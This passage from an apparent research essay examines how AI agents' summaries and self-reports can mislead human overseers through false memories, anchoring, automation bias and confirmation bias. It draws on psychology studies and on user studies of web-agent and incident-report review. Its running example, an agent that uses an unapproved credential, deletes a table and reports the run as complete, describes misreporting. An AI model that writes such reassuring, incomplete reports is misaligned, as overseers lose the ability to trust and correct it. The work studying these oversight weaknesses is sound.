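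The calculation assumes that the two groups remembered the sign equally well before they read anything, which random assignment makes likely. It also assumes that people with no memory of the sign follow a correct summary as often as a wrong one, that those who guess favour neither sign, and that the accurate summary did not revive any faint memories. Its central assumption is that the misleading summary never sways anyone who remembers the sign, but this is the point in dispute.

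Without that assumption, a different account fits equally well. Suppose that 67% of participants remembered the sign when they began reading, and that everyone else guessed, ignoring the summary. The accurate group would then score 84%. If the misleading summary led 58% of those who remembered the sign to choose the wrong one, the misled group would score 45%. On this account, the summary either erased many memories or made people unsure which sign they had seen and which they had read about.

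Testing a group that read no summary could have helped show which account was right. Under the first account, in which readers fill gaps, this group would score about 64%. Under the second, it would score about 84%, the same as people who read an accurate summary. McCloskey and Zaragoza's changed test would also help distinguish the accounts, for instance by asking people to choose between the original sign and a traffic light.

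Another result gives some support to the view that more than 28% of people remembered the sign. According to Khusainov, participants answered the 11 other questions correctly 91.4% of the time, and 96.6% knew that the accident happened in daylight, which the summary did not mention. Allowing for lucky guesses, a score of 91.4% implies that people remembered about 83% of those details. The sign may well have been harder to remember, since daylight fills the screen and a sign is easy to overlook when a car is about to hit someone, but a drop from 83% to 28% would be large. It seems more likely that the summary both filled gaps in people's memories and led them to confuse what they had read with what they had seen than that it did only one of these.

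The calculation does not make the errors less serious, because an overseer who fills a gap from a summary signs the same false report as one whose memory has changed. But the remedies differ. Someone who never took in a detail can take notes the next time they read a transcript. Someone who has confused two sources may recover the right detail if they have to state on a form where they saw each fact. Someone whose memory of the detail is gone has to go back to the transcript.

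### When both texts are written

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) used a text, which is closer to a transcript than a crash video is. The team, which included Loftus, had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and a control group did neither. The researchers then tested what everyone remembered of the article.

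The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. People who read the misleading summary had slightly more false memories than the control group and the honest groups, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to PsyPost's news report on the study, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. Talking to the misleading chatbot also made people less confident in their correct memories.

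This result is only weak evidence that an overseer has little to fear from a wrong summary read after the transcript. The study had 180 people in five groups, or about 36 in each. A comparison of two groups that small will usually detect a difference of two-thirds of a standard deviation but will often miss a smaller one. The participants also took the memory test in the same session as they read the article, so they had little time to forget it. In the calculation above, the gap between an accurate and a misleading summary is (1 − *m*)*g*. If nine readers in ten still remember a detail, and *g* stays at 0.54, the gap shrinks from 39 points to about five, which groups of 36 would probably not reveal.

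A newer experiment, *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), included the delay. In it, 432 people read an accurate written account of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The false report significantly impaired readers' memory of the incident and changed how they judged it. This is probably the closest comparison to an overseer's situation, because both accounts were written, the second looked like an official document, and readers had to judge the incident as well as recall facts.

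An earlier chatbot experiment suggests why conversation might do more harm than a summary. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. Most then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained a false detail, such as a car the robbers had supposedly arrived in. When a chatbot asked the questions, it praised wrong answers and elaborated on them. People who had talked to the chatbot later accepted 36.4% of the false details, compared with 21.6% for people who had answered the same questions on a form and 10.8% for people who had answered none. The chatbot group was also about twice as confident in its false memories as the group that had answered no questions.

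A week later the chatbot group's figure was almost unchanged, at 36.8%, while the figure for people who had answered no questions had risen to 20.4%. The gap between the groups had therefore shrunk from about 26 points to 16. The researchers had also instructed the chatbot to agree with every answer. A reviewer who questions an analysis agent about a run would rarely meet such constant agreement, but a model that tends to agree with its user could have a weaker version of the same effect. Manipulated images can also produce false memories. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), people who saw AI-generated videos made from AI-edited images had about twice as many false recollections as people who saw the unedited images.

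### From participants to overseers

The experiment by Spearing and colleagues indicates that the effect does not depend on having seen the original event on video. Text may make the confusion worse. A transcript and its summary usually appear on the same screen, use the same technical words, and are partly the work of the same model. This resembles Lindsay's difficult condition, in which both accounts came in the same voice. An overseer who remembers the phrase "server timeout" has few clues about whether it came from an error message in the log or from the summary. An overseer who reviews many similar runs may also be remembering a timeout from a different migration that morning.

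Length also matters, because participants in these studies had only 25 seconds of video or a short text to remember, whereas the migration transcript has 400 steps. An engineer who reads it all will probably remember the deleted table, as people remember the daylight, but may not remember whether the tests ran before or after the agent changed the settings. For details like that, *m* could be very low. If *m* were 0.1 and *g* were still 0.54, 79% of readers would be right about the order after an accurate summary and 31% after a misleading one. Agents' reports sometimes give the planned order of events instead of the actual one, so this may be the kind of error that reviewers are most likely to remember as fact.

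None of these experiments tested professional reviewers of agent transcripts. Training could help, because an engineer who knows why a production credential matters is more likely to notice and remember it. Training could also make some false explanations easier to accept, such as a claim that a server timeout interrupted a migration, because an engineer knows that this can happen. It is unclear whether familiarity with AI protects reviewers. In the robbery experiment, people who knew more about AI technology formed more false memories, while people who had used chatbots more formed fewer. This combination of results is odd and may not hold up.

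A reader's loyalties may also matter. In Spearing and colleagues' experiment, the false report had more effect on people who identified strongly with the police. A reviewer who wants the company's agent to look reliable might likewise be more influenced by a summary that makes it look reliable, though nobody has tested this.

Sim and colleagues conclude that AI's mistakes may distort the memories of the people who are supposed to correct them. Their participants had to rely on memory, but an overseer can reopen the record. Spearing and colleagues tested something similar: some participants watched body-camera footage of the incident, and others checked the report for errors. Both measures largely removed the harm, according to the published abstract. The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), is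 more cautious and describes the protection as partial.

People can misremember a record even after seeing it. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017), in *Believing is Seeing*, studied people who watched body-camera footage and also read an officer's report that contained false information. Such reports could lead people to remember things that the footage did not show, according to Discover, a science magazine. Overseers have an advantage over these viewers because logs need less interpretation than footage. A viewer has to interpret a shove or a raised hand, while an overseer can check whether the log contains the command that deleted a database table.

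Spearing and colleagues gave participants the footage as part of the experiment, but a reviewer who feels sure of what happened may not go back to the log. One with only a vague sense of the order of events might check, so confidence matters as much as accuracy. The chatbot in the robbery study made people surer of their false memories, which would discourage checking. Asking a colleague is a poor substitute for checking the log if the colleague read the same summary. If three reviewers each had the 55% error rate of the misled group in the crash experiment and decided by majority vote, they would be wrong about 58% of the time, even if their errors were otherwise independent.

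The remaining difference is timing. A developer who reads a short transcript and its summary together and decides ten minutes later resembles the participants in *Slip Through the Chat*, for whom the effect of a misleading summary was too small to detect. But an incident investigation can take weeks. An investigator may read the crucial passage on Monday, spend ten days on other runs, and then read a summary of the case just before writing it up. Loftus and colleagues found that false information did the most harm when people received it long after the event and just before they were tested. If an outside investigator's access to the transcripts has ended by then, they can check the summary only against their notes and memory.

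## Does a summary read first steer how the transcript is read?

A safety reviewer who reads the summary before the transcript can consult the evidence on screen instead of relying on memory. The summary may still influence how serious the run seems, how charitably they read it, which steps they open, and whether they check anything at all. Psychologists have studied these effects separately, mostly in courts, hospitals and crime laboratories, and some findings apply to transcripts better than others.

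### Starting from someone else's number

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for their own estimates. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% for those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

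Researchers often express the strength of the effect as an anchoring index:

index = (mean judgment after the high anchor − mean judgment after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that people ignored the anchor, and an index of 1 means that their judgments moved as far as the anchor did. For the wheel of fortune, the index calculated from medians is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36.

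Professionals can be just as susceptible. *Anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack) describes an experiment in which judges sentenced a defendant after considering a demand from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months. The index is 8 ÷ 22, again about 0.36.

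*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews a series of such experiments with German judges, prosecutors and junior lawyers. In one, junior lawyers set the prosecutor's demand themselves by rolling dice that were loaded to give either three or nine months. Although 79% of them said the number was irrelevant to their decision, those who rolled the higher number gave longer sentences. Across the series, experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and felt much more certain of their judgments.

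To apply the index to the migration case, suppose a company's summaries include a severity score from 0 to 100. Half of a group of reviewers receive a summary that scores the run at 20, and the other half receive one that scores it at 70. All the reviewers read the same transcript and give their own scores, which average 44 in the first half and 59 in the second. The index is (59 − 44) ÷ (70 − 20), or 0.3. If the company investigates every run that scores above 50, the second half's average score would trigger an investigation, but the first half's would not.

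An index above zero is not always a mistake. A wheel of fortune provides no information about the United Nations, but the score from a model that has processed all 400 steps may reflect something the reviewer missed, so it makes sense to give it some weight. It would be a mistake to give the score the same weight however unreliable it was. The court experiments are worrying because the judges had no grounds for deferring to a computer science student.

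Anchoring is one of the better-supported effects in psychology, although its size varies. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 measurements from earlier studies. On average, high and low anchors moved judgments apart by 0.83 standard deviations, and the effect remained large after the researchers allowed for unpublished null results. It was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had incentives to be accurate, which conflicts with Tversky and Kahneman's findings. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants. They found a difference of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one, and some signs of publication bias.

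Other evidence for anchoring is weaker. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reports that early studies of the prices people would pay or accept found strong anchoring, while later ones found weaker and less consistent effects. Anchors shown too briefly to notice seem to have no effect, since two large attempts to replicate one failed, according to *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. These results offer little reassurance about severity scores, which are relevant and plainly visible, unlike the random numbers in the pricing studies and the hidden ones in the replications. The results on incentives are more encouraging, because a reviewer whose name is on the report has a reason to get it right.

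It is also unclear whether an anchor changes what people believe. On one theory, when people consider whether the anchor could be correct, they more easily think of facts that support it. In the fourth experiment of *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), lawyers thought of incriminating arguments more readily after a high sentencing demand than after a low one. On a rival theory, the anchor only changes how people use the response scale. Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours neither theory.

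If the anchor shifts only how reviewers use the scale, those who answered 44 and 59 would describe the agent's actions the same way, and the company could avoid most of the harm by acting on their descriptions instead of their scores. If the anchor changes which facts come to mind, their descriptions would differ too.

### Headlines and tone

Most self-reports contain no score, but their opening line can influence a reader much as a newspaper headline does. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) tested headlines that were accurate but emphasised a secondary point. One article described two opposite trends in burglary, and its headline mentioned only one. Readers remembered the trend in the headline better than the other. However, according to a New Yorker article quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), they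 still drew sound conclusions from factual articles because they noticed the mismatch and corrected for it. With opinion articles, a misleading headline also distorted readers' conclusions.

In a second experiment, 47 students read invented crime reports, each with a photo of someone involved, such as the victim or culprit. The headline and first paragraph were sometimes about someone other than the person pictured. The students generally preferred victims and prosecutors to culprits, but the headline still affected how they felt about the person in the photo, according to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*.

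"Migration complete" is a headline of this kind, since it is true but not the most important fact about the run. The action log resembles a factual article, so a reviewer who reads it might well notice the mismatch and correct for it. The agent's reasoning and running commentary are closer to an opinion piece, because in them the agent argues for what it is doing. A reviewer who has already read a reassuring headline may be too easily convinced by those arguments.

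*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that a change of tone in a machine summary can change a decision. Models summarised product reviews and media interviews, and another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 26% of cases. Seventy people then read either original reviews or model-written summaries of them and said whether they would buy the products, which included headsets and radios. People chose to buy in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the original. The abstract describes this as people being 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 60% more likely.

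UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that the researchers deliberately picked extreme examples. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's peer reviewers that every summary in the experiment had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. In the first version of the paper, they found changes in sentiment in only about 4% of product-review summaries from each of four models, most often from positive to neutral. If 4% of summaries raise purchases by 32 points, the average rise across all summaries is only 1.3 points, before subtracting the effect of summaries that made reviews sound worse. This kind of error therefore matters much more for the individual decisions it affects than for the average.

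The people in the experiment who read summaries did not see the original reviews, so they were more like an engineer who reads a summary instead of the transcript than a reviewer who reads both. The experiment shows that a distortion of tone carries over into readers' decisions when they have nothing to compare the summary with, but not whether it would persist if they also read the original. A purchase is also partly a matter of taste, and nobody in the study had to justify one, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether an agent had permission to use a password and may have to defend the answer. Nobody read summaries by human writers either, so the study does not show that a person would have kept the tone better.

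### Which steps does the reviewer open?

Unlike someone reading a short article, a reviewer has to choose which parts of a long transcript to open. People often choose evidence that fits what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues studied a similar situation in *Confirmation Bias* (2011). They gave 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students a case that pointed towards the wrong diagnosis. Participants made a preliminary diagnosis, chose which further information to see, and then made a final diagnosis.

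Only 13% of the psychiatrists and 25% of the students searched mainly for information that supported their first diagnosis. Of the psychiatrists who did, 70% ended up with the wrong diagnosis, compared with 47% of those whose search was balanced and 27% of those who looked mainly for contrary information. The 70% figure is imprecise because it is based on about ten people (13% of 75). The psychiatrists who searched one-sidedly may also have been more convinced of their first diagnosis, in which case the search was partly a result of the error. The study is still good evidence that professionals can go wrong by choosing badly among freely available records, and it is also evidence that most of them do not search this way.

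Even an unbiased reviewer can miss something if they take their search terms from the summary. Suppose the reviewer sees "one table restored after an error", searches the log for the table, and reads ten steps on either side of the deletion at step 230. They find the deletion and the repair, but not the credential at step 210. The summary still helped, because 21 steps chosen at random would have had about a 5% chance of including the deletion and the same chance of including step 210. But the reviewer may now feel finished, when a routine search for passwords and permissions would have found the credential in seconds.

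The summary in this example narrows an otherwise neutral search, but a model can also choose which evidence the reviewer sees, as the analysis agents did in the Hugging Face investigation. If the model leaves out passages that contradict its account, even a reviewer who looks hard for contrary evidence will not find it in the excerpts.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias can occur even when the reviewer doesn't have to search for anything. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of the size of this bias in medicine. In the study, 27 radiologists each used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They were shown suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the remaining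 40, 12 were wrong.

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged scans of blood vessels in the brain from 20 cases, with and without AI. In half of the cases, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. The table gives the results of both studies by reader experience.

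| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Harmless brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI | Harmless brain scans rated unremarkable: false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. The most experienced brain-scan readers showed no measured effect, but there were only three of them. The most experienced mammogram readers were still wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. A pilot study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found a 72% chance of a wrong diagnosis after a wrong suggestion, with no significant difference by experience. Experience seems to offer some protection, but not enough for an organisation to rely on safely.

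The radiologists could see the image throughout, so access to the evidence was not enough to prevent automation bias. The bias might be worse with a transcript, because checking a claim against 400 steps takes more effort than looking at an image again. It might also be milder, because a logged command is not ambiguous in the way a mammogram can be. The simulated error rate of 12 in 40 seems high for a medical product, but annotators found unfaithful claims in an even larger share of coding agents' work reports.

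People can also read the evidence correctly and still make the wrong decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists classified breast scans and recommended next steps, with AI risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where the trainees classified the scan correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed their recommendation to follow it. A safety reviewer could similarly note, correctly, that nobody had given the agent the credential, then close the case because the summary rated the run low-risk.

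### The same fingerprints with a different story

Forensic scientists face a version of this problem when they learn about a case before they examine the evidence. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Dror, Charlton and Péron used this mistake to test five experienced examiners in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006). Each examiner was given a pair of prints that he or she had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague falsely told them that the prints were from the Mayfield case, but asked them to ignore this when judging the prints. Three examiners now decided that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original judgment.

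Five people is a very small sample, and the study had no comparison group that saw old prints again without the story. A later study by Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) helps fill this gap. It had 72 examiners rejudge some prints they had judged about seven months earlier, with no misleading context, and about one in ten definite decisions changed. If each of Dror's examiners had the same one-in-ten chance of changing their mind, the chance of four or more doing so would have been less than one in a thousand. The story probably made a difference, unless the researchers happened to choose unusually difficult prints.

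Everyday context has a weaker effect. In *Why Experts Make Errors*, Dror and Charlton (2006) had six examiners each judge again eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. Half of the pairs came with a routine detail, such as the suspect having confessed or having been in custody at the time of the crime. The examiners changed 4 of 24 decisions with the detail and 2 of 24 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

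The effect may extend beyond fingerprints. Two analysts working on a rape case concluded that a suspect's DNA could be in a mixture from the case. They knew that another suspect had implicated him. Dror and Hampikian (2011) sent the same mixture to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. Only one agreed with the original analysts, 12 ruled the man out, and four found the result inconclusive. But there were only two original analysts, and they may have differed from the 17 in ways other than what they knew about the case.

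Context can also make experts more careful. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) gave some fingerprint examiners another expert's supposed conclusion before they compared prints. They made fewer definite judgments and fewer mistakes than the control group. Novices were more easily misled. So an experienced reviewer who suspects that a summary is slanted may become more cautious, while a less experienced one may follow it.

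These studies are relevant to transcripts because the examiners' judgments changed even though they could still see the evidence. The prints were also open to interpretation, as some parts of a transcript are. An account of the case is unlikely to persuade a reviewer that a logged command did not run, but it could more easily affect whether they think the configuration file implied permission to use the credential, or whether they think the agent wrote "an error" to hide something.

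### After a colleague corrects the summary

A reviewer may learn that a summary was wrong after drawing conclusions from it. Johnson and Seifert (1994) studied late corrections using a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message suggested that a cupboard had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one corrected this to say the cupboard had been empty. Readers remembered the correction, yet many still used the paint and gas to explain details such as the thick smoke, or to blame the owners for negligence, a pattern called the continued influence effect. The correction worked better when it came with another cause for the fire, such as evidence of arson.

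Meta-analyses disagree about how much misinformation still influences people after it has been corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a very small remaining influence, with a correlation of 0.05, or a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations. Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants and estimated a much larger difference of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. The two analyses selected different studies, so neither figure is a good prediction for a particular case. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well when the false information came from a credible source, when people had encountered it repeatedly, or when the correction came late. All three could apply in an organisation where several teams copy the same summary into their own documents before anyone checks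 it.

The wording of the original summary matters too. Rich and Zaragoza's *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* compared news reports that stated a false cause with reports that only implied it. In one story, some readers were told that a couple's son was a suspect in a crime, while others read details that suggested his guilt. A correction reduced readers' reliance on the false cause in both groups, but it was much less effective when the report had only implied it. According to Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation*, the researchers tentatively suggest that people who work out a cause for themselves build a richer account of the event.

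Self-reports can imply a cause without stating it. An agent might write, "The server dropped several connections during the migration. One table was restored from backup." Both sentences could be true, but together they suggest that the server caused the loss. A reviewer who accepts this might credit the agent with handling a fault well, refer the case to the infrastructure team, and not check the agent's permissions. If a colleague later points out that the dropped connections didn't affect the table, the reviewer still has no other explanation for the loss, and the case remains with the infrastructure team. A more useful correction would identify the command that deleted the table, so that the reviewer could reconsider each of those decisions.

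## What happens when people review real work through machine summaries?

In those experiments, researchers gave judges, radiologists and fingerprint examiners material arranged to mislead them. People who review agents' work, security incidents or asylum claims get whatever summary the software produces, and they can usually open the original record. The few studies of these reviewers are mostly small, but they give some idea of which errors people miss and how sure they feel when they miss them.

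### Checking a web agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. Magentic-UI shows the agent's plan, a text description of each action, a summary of each group of actions, screenshots, and a final summary with the answer.

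In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts still ended in a wrong result, including ten of the twelve aquarium calculations.

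The only wrong pizza order came from a participant who had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the on-screen log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed it, although checking the cart in the browser would have taken seconds and shown only two. The log consists of descriptions of the agent's steps, so it is closer to a running self-report than to an action log.

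In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six users noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Users did not always check the problems they noticed. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

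Nobody did the tasks without the summaries, so these failures don't show that the summaries made anyone's judgment worse. Some tasks were also beyond the agent's ability, and it would have got them wrong whatever its user noticed. Participants complained that the text was long and repetitive, so the amount of reading, as well as the mistakes in the text, may have caused them to miss errors.

### A flowchart, a cited summary and a checklist

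For the second study, the researchers built three shorter displays by hand. The *flowchart* shows the agent's main actions as boxes in sequence. The *citation* display is a short written justification of the answer, with phrases that link to highlighted screenshots. The *specification* lists the requirements a correct answer must meet, with ticks beside those the agent met, followed by the assumptions the agent made, such as that a family buying museum membership does not want guest passes. It mostly leaves out the sequence of actions.

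Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, used these displays to judge finished runs. The full original record was on screen beside each display. The counts below follow from the published percentages, and for some tasks they include "insufficient information" as a correct response.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
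| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8 min 45 s |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so the differences may be partly due to task difficulty. But the participants' written reasons suggest that the flowchart itself was also a problem. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process. It can't show whether the agent carried out each step properly.

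In the migration case, a flowchart might show "read configuration", "copy tables", "restore one table" and "finish", and an engineer would see nothing odd in it. A list of assumptions would be more useful if it included "any credential in the configuration file is approved for use", but whoever or whatever writes the list would first have to recognise that as an assumption.

People took more than two minutes longer with the specification than with the other displays, partly because they found it hard to follow what the agent had done. They consulted the full record eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display. This may have helped them, because a slightly confusing display gives people a reason to look at the evidence. The researchers suggest testing that idea.

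Participants liked the specification and citation displays best and the full record least. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, the full record came first. They seem to have understood that they would need the full record to find a mistake, even though they preferred using the other displays.

### Faster and surer, but no more accurate

In the final study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record. Readers could click on a requirement to see the relevant text and screenshot, and a coloured symbol showed whether the agent had met the requirement, had failed it, or had not found enough information. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the usual Magentic-UI display and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and which tasks were paired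 with each, which makes this a fairer comparison than the second study.

They reported the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The new display made people faster when they correctly identified a wrong answer (*g* = −0.65), barely changed overall accuracy (*g* = 0.18), and made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (*g* = 0.85).

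The published averages are detailed enough to work out how many judgments lie behind each figure.

| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

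People caught as many wrong answers with the new display as with the usual one. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants rejected with the usual display but accepted with the new one. In this sample, the new display was therefore no improvement for an overseer whose job is to find problems, except perhaps in speed.

Even the gain in speed is uncertain. It was 41 seconds for caught errors, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and only 12 seconds across all judgments. The interval for the rise in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be tiny or large.

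If the rise is real, it matters because it removes a way to catch wrong approvals. With the usual display, people who accepted a wrong answer were about 1.4 points less confident than people who accepted a right one. A manager could have used that difference by asking for a second look at every approval that scored below 4. With the new display, the difference disappeared, and wrong approvals came with slightly more confidence than right ones, so the manager could not have used confidence to tell them apart.

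The green check marks are the most likely explanation for the extra confidence, and the researchers think they may have contributed. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's account even where it was false, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a check mark. In effect, the new display laid out the agent's self-report more clearly. One participant distrusted the check marks because they never indicated any doubt, while another accepted a result because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

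Participants in the study could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several said they would not go to that trouble for a low-stakes task at work.

### Attention outside the laboratory

People who use agents at work describe a similar pattern. The developers whose interviews Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite relied on spot checks. In the first Magentic-UI study, eight of the twelve participants wanted to do something else while the agent ran and review its work afterwards. Many looked mainly at the final result, or opened the record only if something in the result seemed wrong. One described drifting away while an AI tool worked and then wondering what it had done. A participant in the final study said they could "shut [their] brain off" when using such systems, and another expected to check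 only some of a long list of requirements but still find the list reassuring.

When reviewers check the record only if a result looks wrong, what they check depends on how plausible the summary sounds. This is a sensible way to save time, and it catches obvious errors. Anyone would go back to the record after reading that an agent had saved $9,000 on an aquarium visit. They wouldn't go back if the saving was off by $30 because the agent had guessed the price of a child's ticket, or if the summary said "migration complete, one table restored after an error".

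In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that people overseeing an agent need to know what it can and cannot do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it, and be able to step in before a small divergence becomes a serious failure. A summary at the end of a run can help them only to see what the agent did, and it arrives too late for them to step in. The participant who noticed the residency assumption while the agent was still working could ask for a correction, although the agent then failed to provide one. An engineer who learns from a self-report that the agent deleted a table can only check whether the backup is good.

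This evidence is stronger on what people do than on how their attention changes. The Magentic-UI sessions lasted an hour, and the participants knew that researchers were studying how they checked results. Someone who has approved two hundred uneventful runs in a row may well look less carefully at the next one, but showing that would require following the same reviewers for weeks.

### Security analysts judge the summaries

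Participants in the Magentic-UI studies checked everyday tasks that anyone could understand. Security analysts at Google investigate events such as malware infections and stolen passwords, and end each investigation with a short summary for managers, auditors and lawyers. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model could write these summaries. The study involved 18 of the analysts, two-thirds of whom had more than ten years' experience.

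They chose 50 closed cases from 2022 and 2023 and had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, summarize each case file with its final summary removed. Fifteen of the analysts read the files and compared the model's summaries with those that colleagues had written at the time. Across 211 comparisons, they preferred the colleague's summary 128 times (61%) and the model's 83 times (39%). For malware cases, they preferred the colleague's summary 79% of the time.

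The analysts cited factual errors in the model's summary in 42% of comparisons and missing details in 35%. One summary implied that the company's defences had blocked some malware before it ran, when the malware's first stage had in fact run. Another stated that a project's owner was working to improve security, although nothing in the file said so. Both errors were reassuring, but a third summary would have made an incident look worse than it was, because it omitted the finding that nobody had used an exposed key.

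Human authors did much better on facts, with errors cited in only 4% of comparisons, but not on completeness. In 41% of comparisons, the analysts praised the model's summary for including relevant details, many of which the human author had left out. The researchers had told the model to write two or three sentences for a junior colleague and to avoid technical words. Those instructions may have caused some of its omissions, and a current model with better instructions would probably do better.

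But analysts' preferences don't measure accuracy, because they may prefer a summary with a small error if it is fuller or easier to read. They can also object only to errors they notice, and they spent a median of 3 minutes and 23 seconds on each case, including reading the file and both summaries. The researchers could not check the analysts' complaints because the files were too sensitive for them to see. The 42% therefore reflects what analysts objected to, and the true error rate could be higher or lower. One analyst criticised a human-written summary for what appeared to be many hallucinations, a word for things that a model makes up.

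The analysts in this experiment were also unusually well placed to catch mistakes, because they had just read the file and their task was to compare two accounts of it. The usual readers of these summaries have neither advantage. A lawyer who reads that the company blocked the malware has no second account to compare it with. The study did not track the decisions that managers or lawyers based on the summaries.

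### Drafts that a person signs

Kramer and colleagues also had analysts edit 75 of the model's summaries into final versions. The analysts reported correcting at least one factual error in 59% of the summaries. The median edit changed 27% of the text, but about a quarter of the summaries changed by less than 1%.

Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited drafts in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%). This is weaker evidence for having people and models write summaries together than it looks, because colleagues had written the originals during live investigations, possibly in a hurry, while the edited drafts came from a second person reading the case at leisure. Analysts also wrote 67 summaries from scratch during the experiment, which would have made a fairer comparison, but the researchers left them out. The analysts who did the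 editing were evenly split on whether it produced better summaries.

One analyst said that writing a summary had forced them to step back, confirm that the investigation had followed every lead, and check whether the story made sense. Writing it also made the case easier to remember months later. An analyst who only corrects a fluent draft may skip these checks without noticing, because the draft already reads like a finished story.

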